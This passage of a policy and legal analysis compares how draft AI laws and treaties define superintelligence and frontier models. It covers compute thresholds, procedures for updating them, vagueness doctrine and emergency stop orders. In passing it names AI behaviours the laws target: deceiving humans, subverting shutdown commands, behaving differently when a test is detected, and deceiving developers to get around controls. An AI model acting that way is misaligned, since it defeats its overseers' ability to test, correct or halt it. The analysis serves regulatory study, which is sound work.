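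The jury then has to decide whether the company was reckless, meaning that it failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The answer could depend on when the company tested the model. If the model broke into 38 networks in a test halfway through training and the company carried on, the prosecution has a good case, because the court must consider any failure to act on test results. If the company never tested the model, the jury might well see that as a failure to consider the risk.

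Extra precautions would help the company only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not just manage its dangers. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would probably count in its favor, but keeping the finished model on an isolated computer probably wouldn't.

| Question | How the court would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the model get better at breaking into networks? | Measurement |
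| Did it do so independently? | Records of what people did, then a judgment about whether they really directed it |
| Was the improvement material? | Expert judgment, with any official thresholds as evidence |
| Was there a substantial risk of superintelligence? | Neither, because the draft presumes it |
| Did the company take the required precautions? | Mostly a check of its records |
| Would a reasonable developer have gone ahead? | The jury's judgment |

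The prosecutor would not have to show that the model could neutralize the police or the army. The company could be guilty even if nobody had built a system that met the definition in section 3. That central definition would therefore matter much less in court than the four skills and the jury's idea of a reasonable developer.

A company that improves a skill on purpose is in a worse position, because the draft treats work designed to materially improve a skill as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. A security firm, for example, might train a model to break into hospital networks so that the hospitals can repair the flaws before criminals find them. The prosecutor would not need to prove recklessness, and the firm's good intentions would not be a defense. The firm could argue that it trained the model only for tests the hospitals had authorized, but that would not change the model's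 skill.

The draft has some protections for people who find a dangerous result by accident. The government would have to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months so that fear of prosecution didn't stop people from coming forward. The London company might avoid charges by reporting its score promptly, but the draft leaves the details to later regulations.

Hacking draws on general programming ability, so almost any much better general model is likely to be better at one or more of the four skills. The draft covers this by requiring precautions for other abilities that could carry over into those skills. If followed strictly, the rules could stop most progress in general AI in the UK. People have good reason to want that if they think nobody can tell how close superintelligence is. But stopping that progress is a much larger step than banning machines that can defeat the army, and MPs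 who support the ban in section 3 may not realize they would be voting for both.

### The six traits in the American bill

The Sanders-Casar bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, a system that displays any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. Unlike the British draft, which is based on whether a model has improved, the American bill is based only on what a model can do, so a model that nobody had changed for years could still be illegal.

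The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and Reason names hacking into computers as another. Roll Call lists three more, which are deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth may be resisting shutdown, since the summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill includes "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities that the new federal agency would have developers remove.

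As paraphrased, several of these traits are very broad, although the bill's exact wording may narrow them. For example, a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and an AI agent that writes itself a new tool has arguably modified its own functions. The ban on possession also covers many people and organizations besides AI companies. If a model that anyone can download displays one of the traits, a student with a copy on a laptop possesses a banned system, and so does a university laboratory that studies how such models deceive people.

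The bill also uses a compute threshold, but only for its temporary pause on training with 10^25 operations or more. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The pause has no fixed end date, and a government that disliked AI could extend it by leaving a few of the department's posts empty.

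Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. It bases this on the sponsors' remarks about automated research and about current models being able to hack into computers. Reason also objects that the bill appears to punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This second objection is weak because restricting precursors is meant to prevent harm, as is the law against carrying burglary tools.

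The main objection is stronger, although the sponsors have a possible reply on AI research. Reason argues that a system which automates research meets the first trait whether or not it "greatly" accelerates anything. A defender could answer that the trait refers to automating "the process" of research, which suggests the whole process. If automating any small part were enough, the drafters would have had little need to add "greatly accelerate". On that reading, a model that writes code for human researchers does not automate the process, so it would meet the trait only if it greatly accelerated the work.

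AI may speed up AI research and development a lot. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If so, AI alone had raised the rate of improvement by more than half. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly", but a company could not safely assume that it doesn't. The narrower reading also doesn't address the hacking trait.

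Before Reason's article appeared, the bill's supporters had mostly argued for stopping the technology. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies also support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

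These arguments don't contradict the claim that current models have the listed traits. If the sponsors want to ban current models, Reason has described the bill correctly and the disagreement is about whether such a ban is wise. If they want to ban only future models, the bill needs thresholds for the traits, such as how much help with weapons makes a model illegal.

### Casar's narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

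In November 2026 Casar proposed a smaller bill to ban only one precursor, recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. In a podcast interview, Casar called this "skinny bill" "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But that bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

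There is a serious argument for singling out automated AI research as a precursor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems could fully automate AI research, companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, and AI would progress much faster. The gains could come from better software alone, without waiting for new chips. Society might then have too little time to adapt. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, makes the more modest claim that the use of AI in AI research is especially consequential and should be watched.

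Rapid recursive self-improvement could happen on chips that a company already owns, so a government that only counted chips might not notice it. That is a good reason to regulate the research directly, but a law would need to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary software work. Developers have long used programs to choose training settings automatically. They also use models to write code, grade other models' answers and produce training data. In all these cases, existing AI helps make better AI.

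One option is to define the term by the share of research that AI does, but that share is a poor guide to speed. If AI did its part of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take half as long with AI doing half the work, a tenth as long at 90%, and a hundredth as long at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore make research ten times faster, though the share would rise by only nine percentage points.

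A definition could refer to speed directly, as "greatly accelerate" does. Someone would then have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which can't be observed. METR's estimate shows that outsiders can attempt this, but it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. A company's lawyers would also contest the assumptions behind such an estimate.

A third option is to ban only a closed loop, in which AI designs and trains its successor with no human involvement. This is the clearest rule but also the easiest to avoid, because a company could break the loop by having one employee approve each new version. ControlAI's "material autonomy" has the same weakness. Requiring people to understand the work they approve would be better, but inspectors would have to check whether they did. The skinny bill's definition would be no easier to write than the larger bill's.

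### Draft treaties on superintelligence

A ban in one country can push the work abroad, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Campaigners and researchers have therefore also drafted treaties.

One draft treaty from 2025 defines superintelligence as AI whose mental performance so far exceeds that of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition requires both superiority to humans and a threat to them, which the Sanders-Casar bill treats as alternatives. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets the definition, so the parties must assume that a developer is trying to create superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from the treaty's international agency. The British draft has a similar presumption, but it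 depends on an expert's opinion on a skill rather than on a limit that inspectors can check.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be allowed only under monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one. It is also a fiftieth of what developers used for the largest models of 2024, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, which is the faster of the estimates, a legal training run could match the best models of 2024 after a little over two years.

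The agreement limits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10^23 operations. That is 0.1% of the compute used for a model trained with 10^26 operations. The other treaty counts any further training of a model that existed before it took effect as post-training. Without such a rule, a company could keep improving one of today's largest models in a series of training runs, each just below the limit for new models.

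The same treaty also addresses a weakness of compute thresholds, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. A developer would have to count the total operations in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company could not stay under the limit by switching its Rubin chips to 8-bit numbers and reporting the 16-bit figure.

It also defines the groups of chips that need watching as those with more total capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI training since 2023. The drafters doubled a limit of eight that they considered clearly safe, and judged that 16 was probably still safe for some time. The limit can later be changed through the treaty's procedures.

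Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. At 40% of full speed, they would take five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group that size is not much use for breaking the main limit. But they would reach 10^22, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a five-year training run would take ten months after one year of improvement and about seven weeks after two.

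A fixed limit on chips would therefore work only if algorithms stopped improving so quickly, so the institute's agreement also restricts dangerous AI research. The other treaty defines research methods to include model design, the selection and generation of training data, and reinforcement learning, but not techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. Users could still get better results from an existing model by giving it more time to reason.

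The only international AI treaty that governments have negotiated and opened for signature instead defines AI broadly. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. The convention follows the OECD in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers a film recommender as well as the most capable model in the world.

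The convention has no category for advanced systems and does not mention compute or general ability. Governments are supposed to adjust their measures to the likelihood and severity of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But the convention largely excludes national defense and research on systems that nobody can use yet. It would therefore mostly not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory, although a ban on superintelligence would have to apply at that stage.

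### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who want a treaty on superintelligence often compare it with nuclear arms control. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned specific precursors with exact limits, rather than weapons that might end humanity. Its examples include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

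These figures are real but come from outside the main treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg figure to plan its inspections. It is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A country with 7 kg still has to account for all of it. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among countries that export missile technology.

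The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself contains no such number. It forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but doesn't define "nuclear weapon". It also requires those countries to let inspectors weigh and count their nuclear material. A better example of an exact limit is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch crews destroy them.

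This history partly supports both approaches to superintelligence. A general ban can work without an exact definition if the parties broadly agree on what they are banning and can inspect something needed to build it. Governments agreed on what a nuclear weapon was because nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. There is no such example of superintelligence, so a treaty would have to rely more on inspections.

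Chips are the best counterpart to plutonium because they are scarce physical objects. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. A group of sixteen chips is harder to find because it fits in two servers, but it is also a much smaller threat than a hidden data center, at least at first.

A chip's use is harder to inspect than plutonium's. The same chips can train a hacking model at night and read hospital scans during the day, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The draft treaty with the 16-chip limit calls methods of finding this out "chip-use verification". Inspectors might look at a data center's records or measure the traffic between its chips, but companies would want to protect their customers' data and their own trade secrets.

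A more serious difference is that the compute needed for dangerous AI may fall much faster than the plutonium needed for a bomb. The plutonium bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg, and the American government has since said publicly that 4 kg can be enough, a third less. AI developers may cut the compute they need for a given ability by more than 80% in a single year. An inspection threshold for chips would therefore need constant revision, and every revision would need the support of countries whose companies had invested in the chips.

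The comparison with nuclear material fails more completely for abilities. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so inspectors may not be able to measure its abilities as reliably as they can weigh plutonium. Unlike plutonium, a model can also be copied. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. If a country deleted a banned model, inspectors could confirm that one set of computers no longer held it, but a copy might remain on a disk elsewhere.

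A treaty could set an exact threshold for abilities, as the post wants, by banning any model that copies itself to a new computer in five out of ten attempts. But the 8 kg figure has a basis in physics, and nothing comparable makes five the right number of attempts. The result would also depend on how well the test computers were secured. The rule would look exact, but most of the uncertainty would remain in the design of the test.

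Research is the hardest precursor to compare with nuclear weapons development. Nuclear treaties could leave physics research unrestricted because nobody can build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, however good the design. In AI, a better idea can replace most of the hardware. A treaty that limited chips but not research would therefore have to keep lowering its limits until they covered computers that ordinary companies and universities use. To avoid that, the parties would have to restrict ideas, which inspectors can't count and researchers can carry across borders in their heads.

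## Who applies the definition and who can change it

Compute limits have to change as algorithms improve. Who can change them, and how quickly, depends mostly on whether they are in a statute, which a legislature passes, or in a regulation, which an agency or minister writes under powers that a statute grants.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares definitions in statutes with definitions in agency regulations. Agencies can write more detailed rules than legislatures and change them more easily, and their staff usually know more about a technical subject. A statute takes more work to pass and can fail at more stages, but it has the backing of elected lawmakers, and courts have fewer grounds for overturning it. A regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally can't override it.

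Many laws combine a broad definition in the statute with technical criteria set by an agency. Congress could define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk to public safety, and direct an agency to publish the compute threshold and tests that identify such models. When the threshold went out of date, the agency could replace it without Congress amending the law. If the new threshold covered models that posed no serious risk, a developer could sue.

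### Four ways to change a definition

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the Energy Secretary could propose by rule a replacement for the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The resolution would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The bill provides no fast track, so ending debate in the Senate would normally take 60 votes. Congress could change the threshold sooner by amending the law itself. The bill requires the Secretary to recommend strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", but the threshold would stay at 10^26 for all seven years of the testing program unless Congress acted.

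The European Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that amends limited parts of an EU law. Before adopting one, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. The act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks, but only new legislation could replace the underlying test of "high-impact capabilities".

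California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. Most California bills pass by September and take effect the following January, so a change recommended in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. An urgent bill can take effect immediately if two thirds of each house vote for it.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill leaves much of the detail to the Home Secretary, who could add to the list of restricted resources and set tests for dangerous skills. British ministers usually make changes like these through statutory instruments. Most instruments take effect unless either house of Parliament votes against them within 40 days, while others need a vote in favor. Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979.

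| Text | Who proposes a change | Who has to agree | Rough time until it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary | Both houses of Congress and the president | A year or more, if Congress votes at all |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Nobody, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Six months to a year |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | Both houses of the legislature and the governor | About a year |
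| ControlAI's draft | Home Secretary | Parliament, often just by not objecting | One to three months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about a quarter in two months and by five sixths in a year. The British procedure could keep up with that, and the European one could avoid falling far behind. But the speed of the British procedure would also let a Home Secretary, with very little debate, widen a law that carries life sentences.

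Officials who have the power to act quickly may also be slow to use it. The Commerce Department had almost 15 months to write its conditions under Executive Order 14110 and did not finish. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that it takes several months to several years to reach the final rule. A White House office also reviews the most economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

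An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule that banned the sale of certain AI chips to China. Congress could also shorten the procedure for AI definitions or set a deadline.

### The supercomputer limit

The procedure for changing the American limit on supercomputer exports was faster than most of these, but the controls still failed. The limit started at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The president could raise it without new legislation, as President Clinton did in 1994, to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it was first 7,000 MTOPS and had reached 190,000 by 2002, almost a thousand times the original limit.

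Congress slowed the process down in 1997, after an American company's computers were found at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and required the president to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before raising that level. Ordinary computers soon reached it, and in 1999 Apple boasted in an advertisement that the American government had classified its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

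Raising the limit could not fix the larger problem, which was that MTOPS measured the speed of a single machine. By the late 1990s, a buyer could link dozens of cheap computers, each below the limit, into a system as powerful as a controlled computer. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years before that.

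Training compute may also be becoming a less reliable measure of capability, since distillation and extra computing after training both make a model more capable than its own training compute suggests. An official who could change only the compute threshold would have the same problem as the export officials. California's SB 1047 would have put a state agency in that position. The European Commission is better off because it can also add benchmarks.

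AI thresholds are also politically harder to update than export limits on computers were. Faster chips made higher export limits necessary, and computer makers wanted them. But to keep covering the same AI abilities, officials have to lower a compute threshold, which brings more companies under the law. Those companies will probably resist.

### What American agencies may define

Even a willing agency may lack the legal power to update a definition. For 40 years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency's view only if they find it persuasive.

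*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. An energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term was not precise enough to settle every case. In 2010 the department issued a rule that counted motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors from 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.

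Today the department would first have to persuade the court that Congress meant to let it define the term. The law required the department to set standards and testing requirements for small motors, but did not explicitly require it to define which motors were small. If the court found no such permission, it would choose between the department's definition and the manufacturers' based on which better fit the statute.

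The same could happen to a federal law that regulated "frontier models" and defined them only as models of exceptional ability. Suppose an agency set the threshold at 10^25 operations and a developer with a model at 3×10^25 sued, arguing that exceptional models start at 10^26. Before 2024, the agency needed only a reasonable reading of the law to win. Now a judge with no background in machine learning might have to choose between the two numbers. Justice Elena Kagan raised this problem in her dissent, listing rules to "constrain the development of A.I." among the questions that courts would now control.

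*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that Kagan probably overstated the effect on AI, because Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly telling an agency to define a term and update it. But it is hard for Congress to know in advance how much to authorize. If it authorizes an agency only to update a compute threshold, and a new kind of model makes compute irrelevant, the agency may have no power to use a different test.

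A very broad authorization has its own risk, because it may not satisfy the major questions doctrine. This doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a test of ability after a new kind of system reaches the highest abilities with little compute. A court could rule that Congress never clearly approved licensing such an important part of the economy on such a subjective basis.

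Another doctrine, nondelegation, forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power. It currently matters much less, because a law satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept that easy test in a 2025 case on telephone subsidies, and it has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. If the Court made the test stricter, Congress would have to give an agency real guidance about what a frontier model is.

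### Vague crimes in American and European law

US courts also hold a criminal law void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it however they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this test to a law requiring at least 15 years in prison for people caught with a gun after three convictions for serious crimes. Those included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. The Court held that these uncertainties together made that wording void.

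The threat half of the Sanders-Casar definition has a similar structure, and the bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years. Jurors would have to imagine what a system could do if it tried to disempower humanity, then decide how much ability was enough. A prosecutor could reply that *Johnson* concerned imaginary crimes, and that the Court did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. The AI system would be real and experts could test it, but their tests would still be evidence about something the system had never done.

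The bill's supporters have other answers too. Courts tolerate vaguer wording when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, and the bill requires at least recklessness. Courts also expect businesses to consult lawyers and regulators. And judges often narrow a vague law instead of striking it down, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 when it limited a broadly worded fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. A developer whose system obviously met the definition would probably lose a vagueness challenge. A company would have a better case if its model had only a precursor trait, such as the ability to "greatly accelerate" AI research, because many of today's models are arguably close to having that ability.

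Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to define crimes clearly enough that people can foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them criminally liable. The European Court of Human Rights expects more foresight from professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacists could sell, including vitamin C, complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court rejected the complaint, partly because a manager could have taken legal advice and learned of the risk. It would expect even more foresight from an AI company with a legal department. But the company's lawyers would have no earlier rulings on superintelligence to consult, as the supermarket's lawyers had on vitamin C.

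British courts also accept some vagueness in the definition of very serious crimes. Gross negligence manslaughter carries up to life in prison, and the jury decides how bad the negligence has to be. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that this made the crime too uncertain. Jurors in such a case can compare the doctor's conduct with ordinary medical practice, but they would have no comparable experience to help them decide whether a system "can" cause serious damage to national security by getting around the police.

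Vagueness is nevertheless a greater legal danger to the American bill than to the British one, because judges can strike down an act of Congress but not an act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British judges can interpret an act to fit the European Convention on Human Rights or declare it incompatible, but a declaration leaves the act in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

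Regulators could reduce the uncertainty in both countries by giving developers binding answers in advance. ControlAI's draft lets the government publish tests and thresholds, but they count only as evidence. If passing an official test protected developers from prosecution, they would have a binding answer, but the official who wrote the test would largely decide what counted as a crime.

### The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

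Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would give officials much of this power. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July as H.R. 9925. It defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies.

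| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

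The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than SB 53's $500 million a year, so it would cover most start-ups that have begun selling a product. It would still exclude a start-up that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing.

The definition of catastrophic risk mostly follows SB 53, but adds cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That would cover some hacking that a person directs, which SB 53 leaves out. The July bill's list of safety incidents includes models that deceive their developers to get around controls. A discussion draft from June did not include them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

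Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking better algorithms into account. But the official could only "increase" the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

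Suppose a company has $20 billion in revenue, spends $12 billion on AI development and trains every model with 8×10^25 operations. It meets both financial conditions for the highest tier, but none of the three tiers applies because its models fall below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier developer. The Under Secretary could publish a report about the problem but could not lower the threshold to fix it. *Loper Bright* would make it even harder to read that power into the law, since Congress would have explicitly granted only the power to raise the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations, so this gap already matters.

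Any increase in the threshold would take effect at least 180 days after final publication, the same wait Congress once imposed on the supercomputer limit. The delay does little harm, because it only keeps some companies covered for a few more months. It would matter more if the official could lower the threshold.

The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). A court would very likely read this as paragraph 12, since that paragraph contains the threshold and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Congress would presumably correct the error before passing the bill.

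### Orders to stop a model

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of the harm. A model that might help someone release a pathogen in five years presents a risk today, so read literally, "imminent" adds very little. A judge might well give the word more weight, but the Secretary would have a lot of discretion.

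Most of the limits on this power are procedural. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, although the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

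An order also identifies the specific model its recipient must stop using. A company that keeps using the model can't plausibly claim that the law was unclear, and criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. The bill therefore avoids most of the vagueness problem in the superintelligence bans.

American drug law offers a precedent. In the 1980s chemists got around drug laws by slightly changing a banned molecule, so Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new substance to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". People could then go to prison over a substance that an official had banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991), finding that Congress had limited the official's discretion enough. AI developers could similarly retrain a banned model slightly and rename it, so an order banning a model would also have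 to cover close variants.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and the other two proposals are newer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

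The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says this emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger" and calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes".

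The draft also avoids having to define recursive self-improvement, which has been a problem for bans on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, could instead require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The center could change the bounds as it learned more. Because the draft grants this power explicitly, the power would probably survive *Loper Bright*, though a company could still argue that a particular bound went further than Congress had clearly allowed.

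Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of almost 15 in 18 months.

### Judges, officials and political pressure

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one because its developer has criticized the president, or ignore a dangerous one because its developer is an ally. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and Politico published in October 2026, would restrict official power much more. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have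 to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, the department also could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft would also block many state laws. Hashim attributes these choices to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

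Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and a judge with a secure job is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. But under the draft, the government must win its case before anyone can stop the model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government can stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. A wrongful order could cost a company 45 days of sales, a serious but survivable loss. If someone is using a model to attack hospitals, a 45-day delay in stopping it could be much worse.

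The proposals also differ in what happens if the official does nothing.

| Proposal | Who decides whether to stop a model | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review | The developer can keep using and selling the model |
| MONITOR Act | The government, before release | The developer can't release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, after government tests | The developer can release a model that meets the standards |
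| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer can keep using and selling the model |

Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, an administration could punish a company by leaving its application unanswered. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each decision and letting the company sue if the agency misses it. Where the law relies on emergency powers, an administration could protect a favored company by not using them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to act but doesn't require it, and it forbids every other federal official to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

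*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also suggests that a frontier model could be one whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, and compares this to American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and needs permission. An AI regulator could remove a model from the frontier category after studying it. But developers update their models constantly, and almost every update would count as new, so the regulator would need some other test, perhaps compute, to decide which models were worth studying. The regulator could also declare a friendly company's model well understood after a quick look, so the law would have to make it publish its reasons.

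The White House has imposed requirements without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), which President Trump announced in October 2026, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. None of the bills could work nearly as fast. But a president can usually withdraw a White House requirement easily, as Trump did when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

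## Which risks each definition catches and misses

Officials can correct a definition only after someone notices what it misses. The six cases below test all five kinds of definition. The first five cases involve dangers that worry alignment researchers, and the sixth is a useful system that a safety law should probably not cover.

### A leading model under the compute threshold

New abilities often appear first in the strongest models, so regulators want to examine those models early, before criminals use them or a model acts in ways nobody intended. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy and could miss risky systems. Anthropic's disclosure shows that this can happen even among leading models.

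A threshold of 10^26 operations misses such a model, although Europe's 10^25 threshold may cover it. A definition based on general ability covers it if someone runs the tests. So does a list of dangerous abilities, because the leading models of 2026 are good at hacking.

But California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill apply these better definitions only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they miss any model that either the definition or the compute threshold misses.

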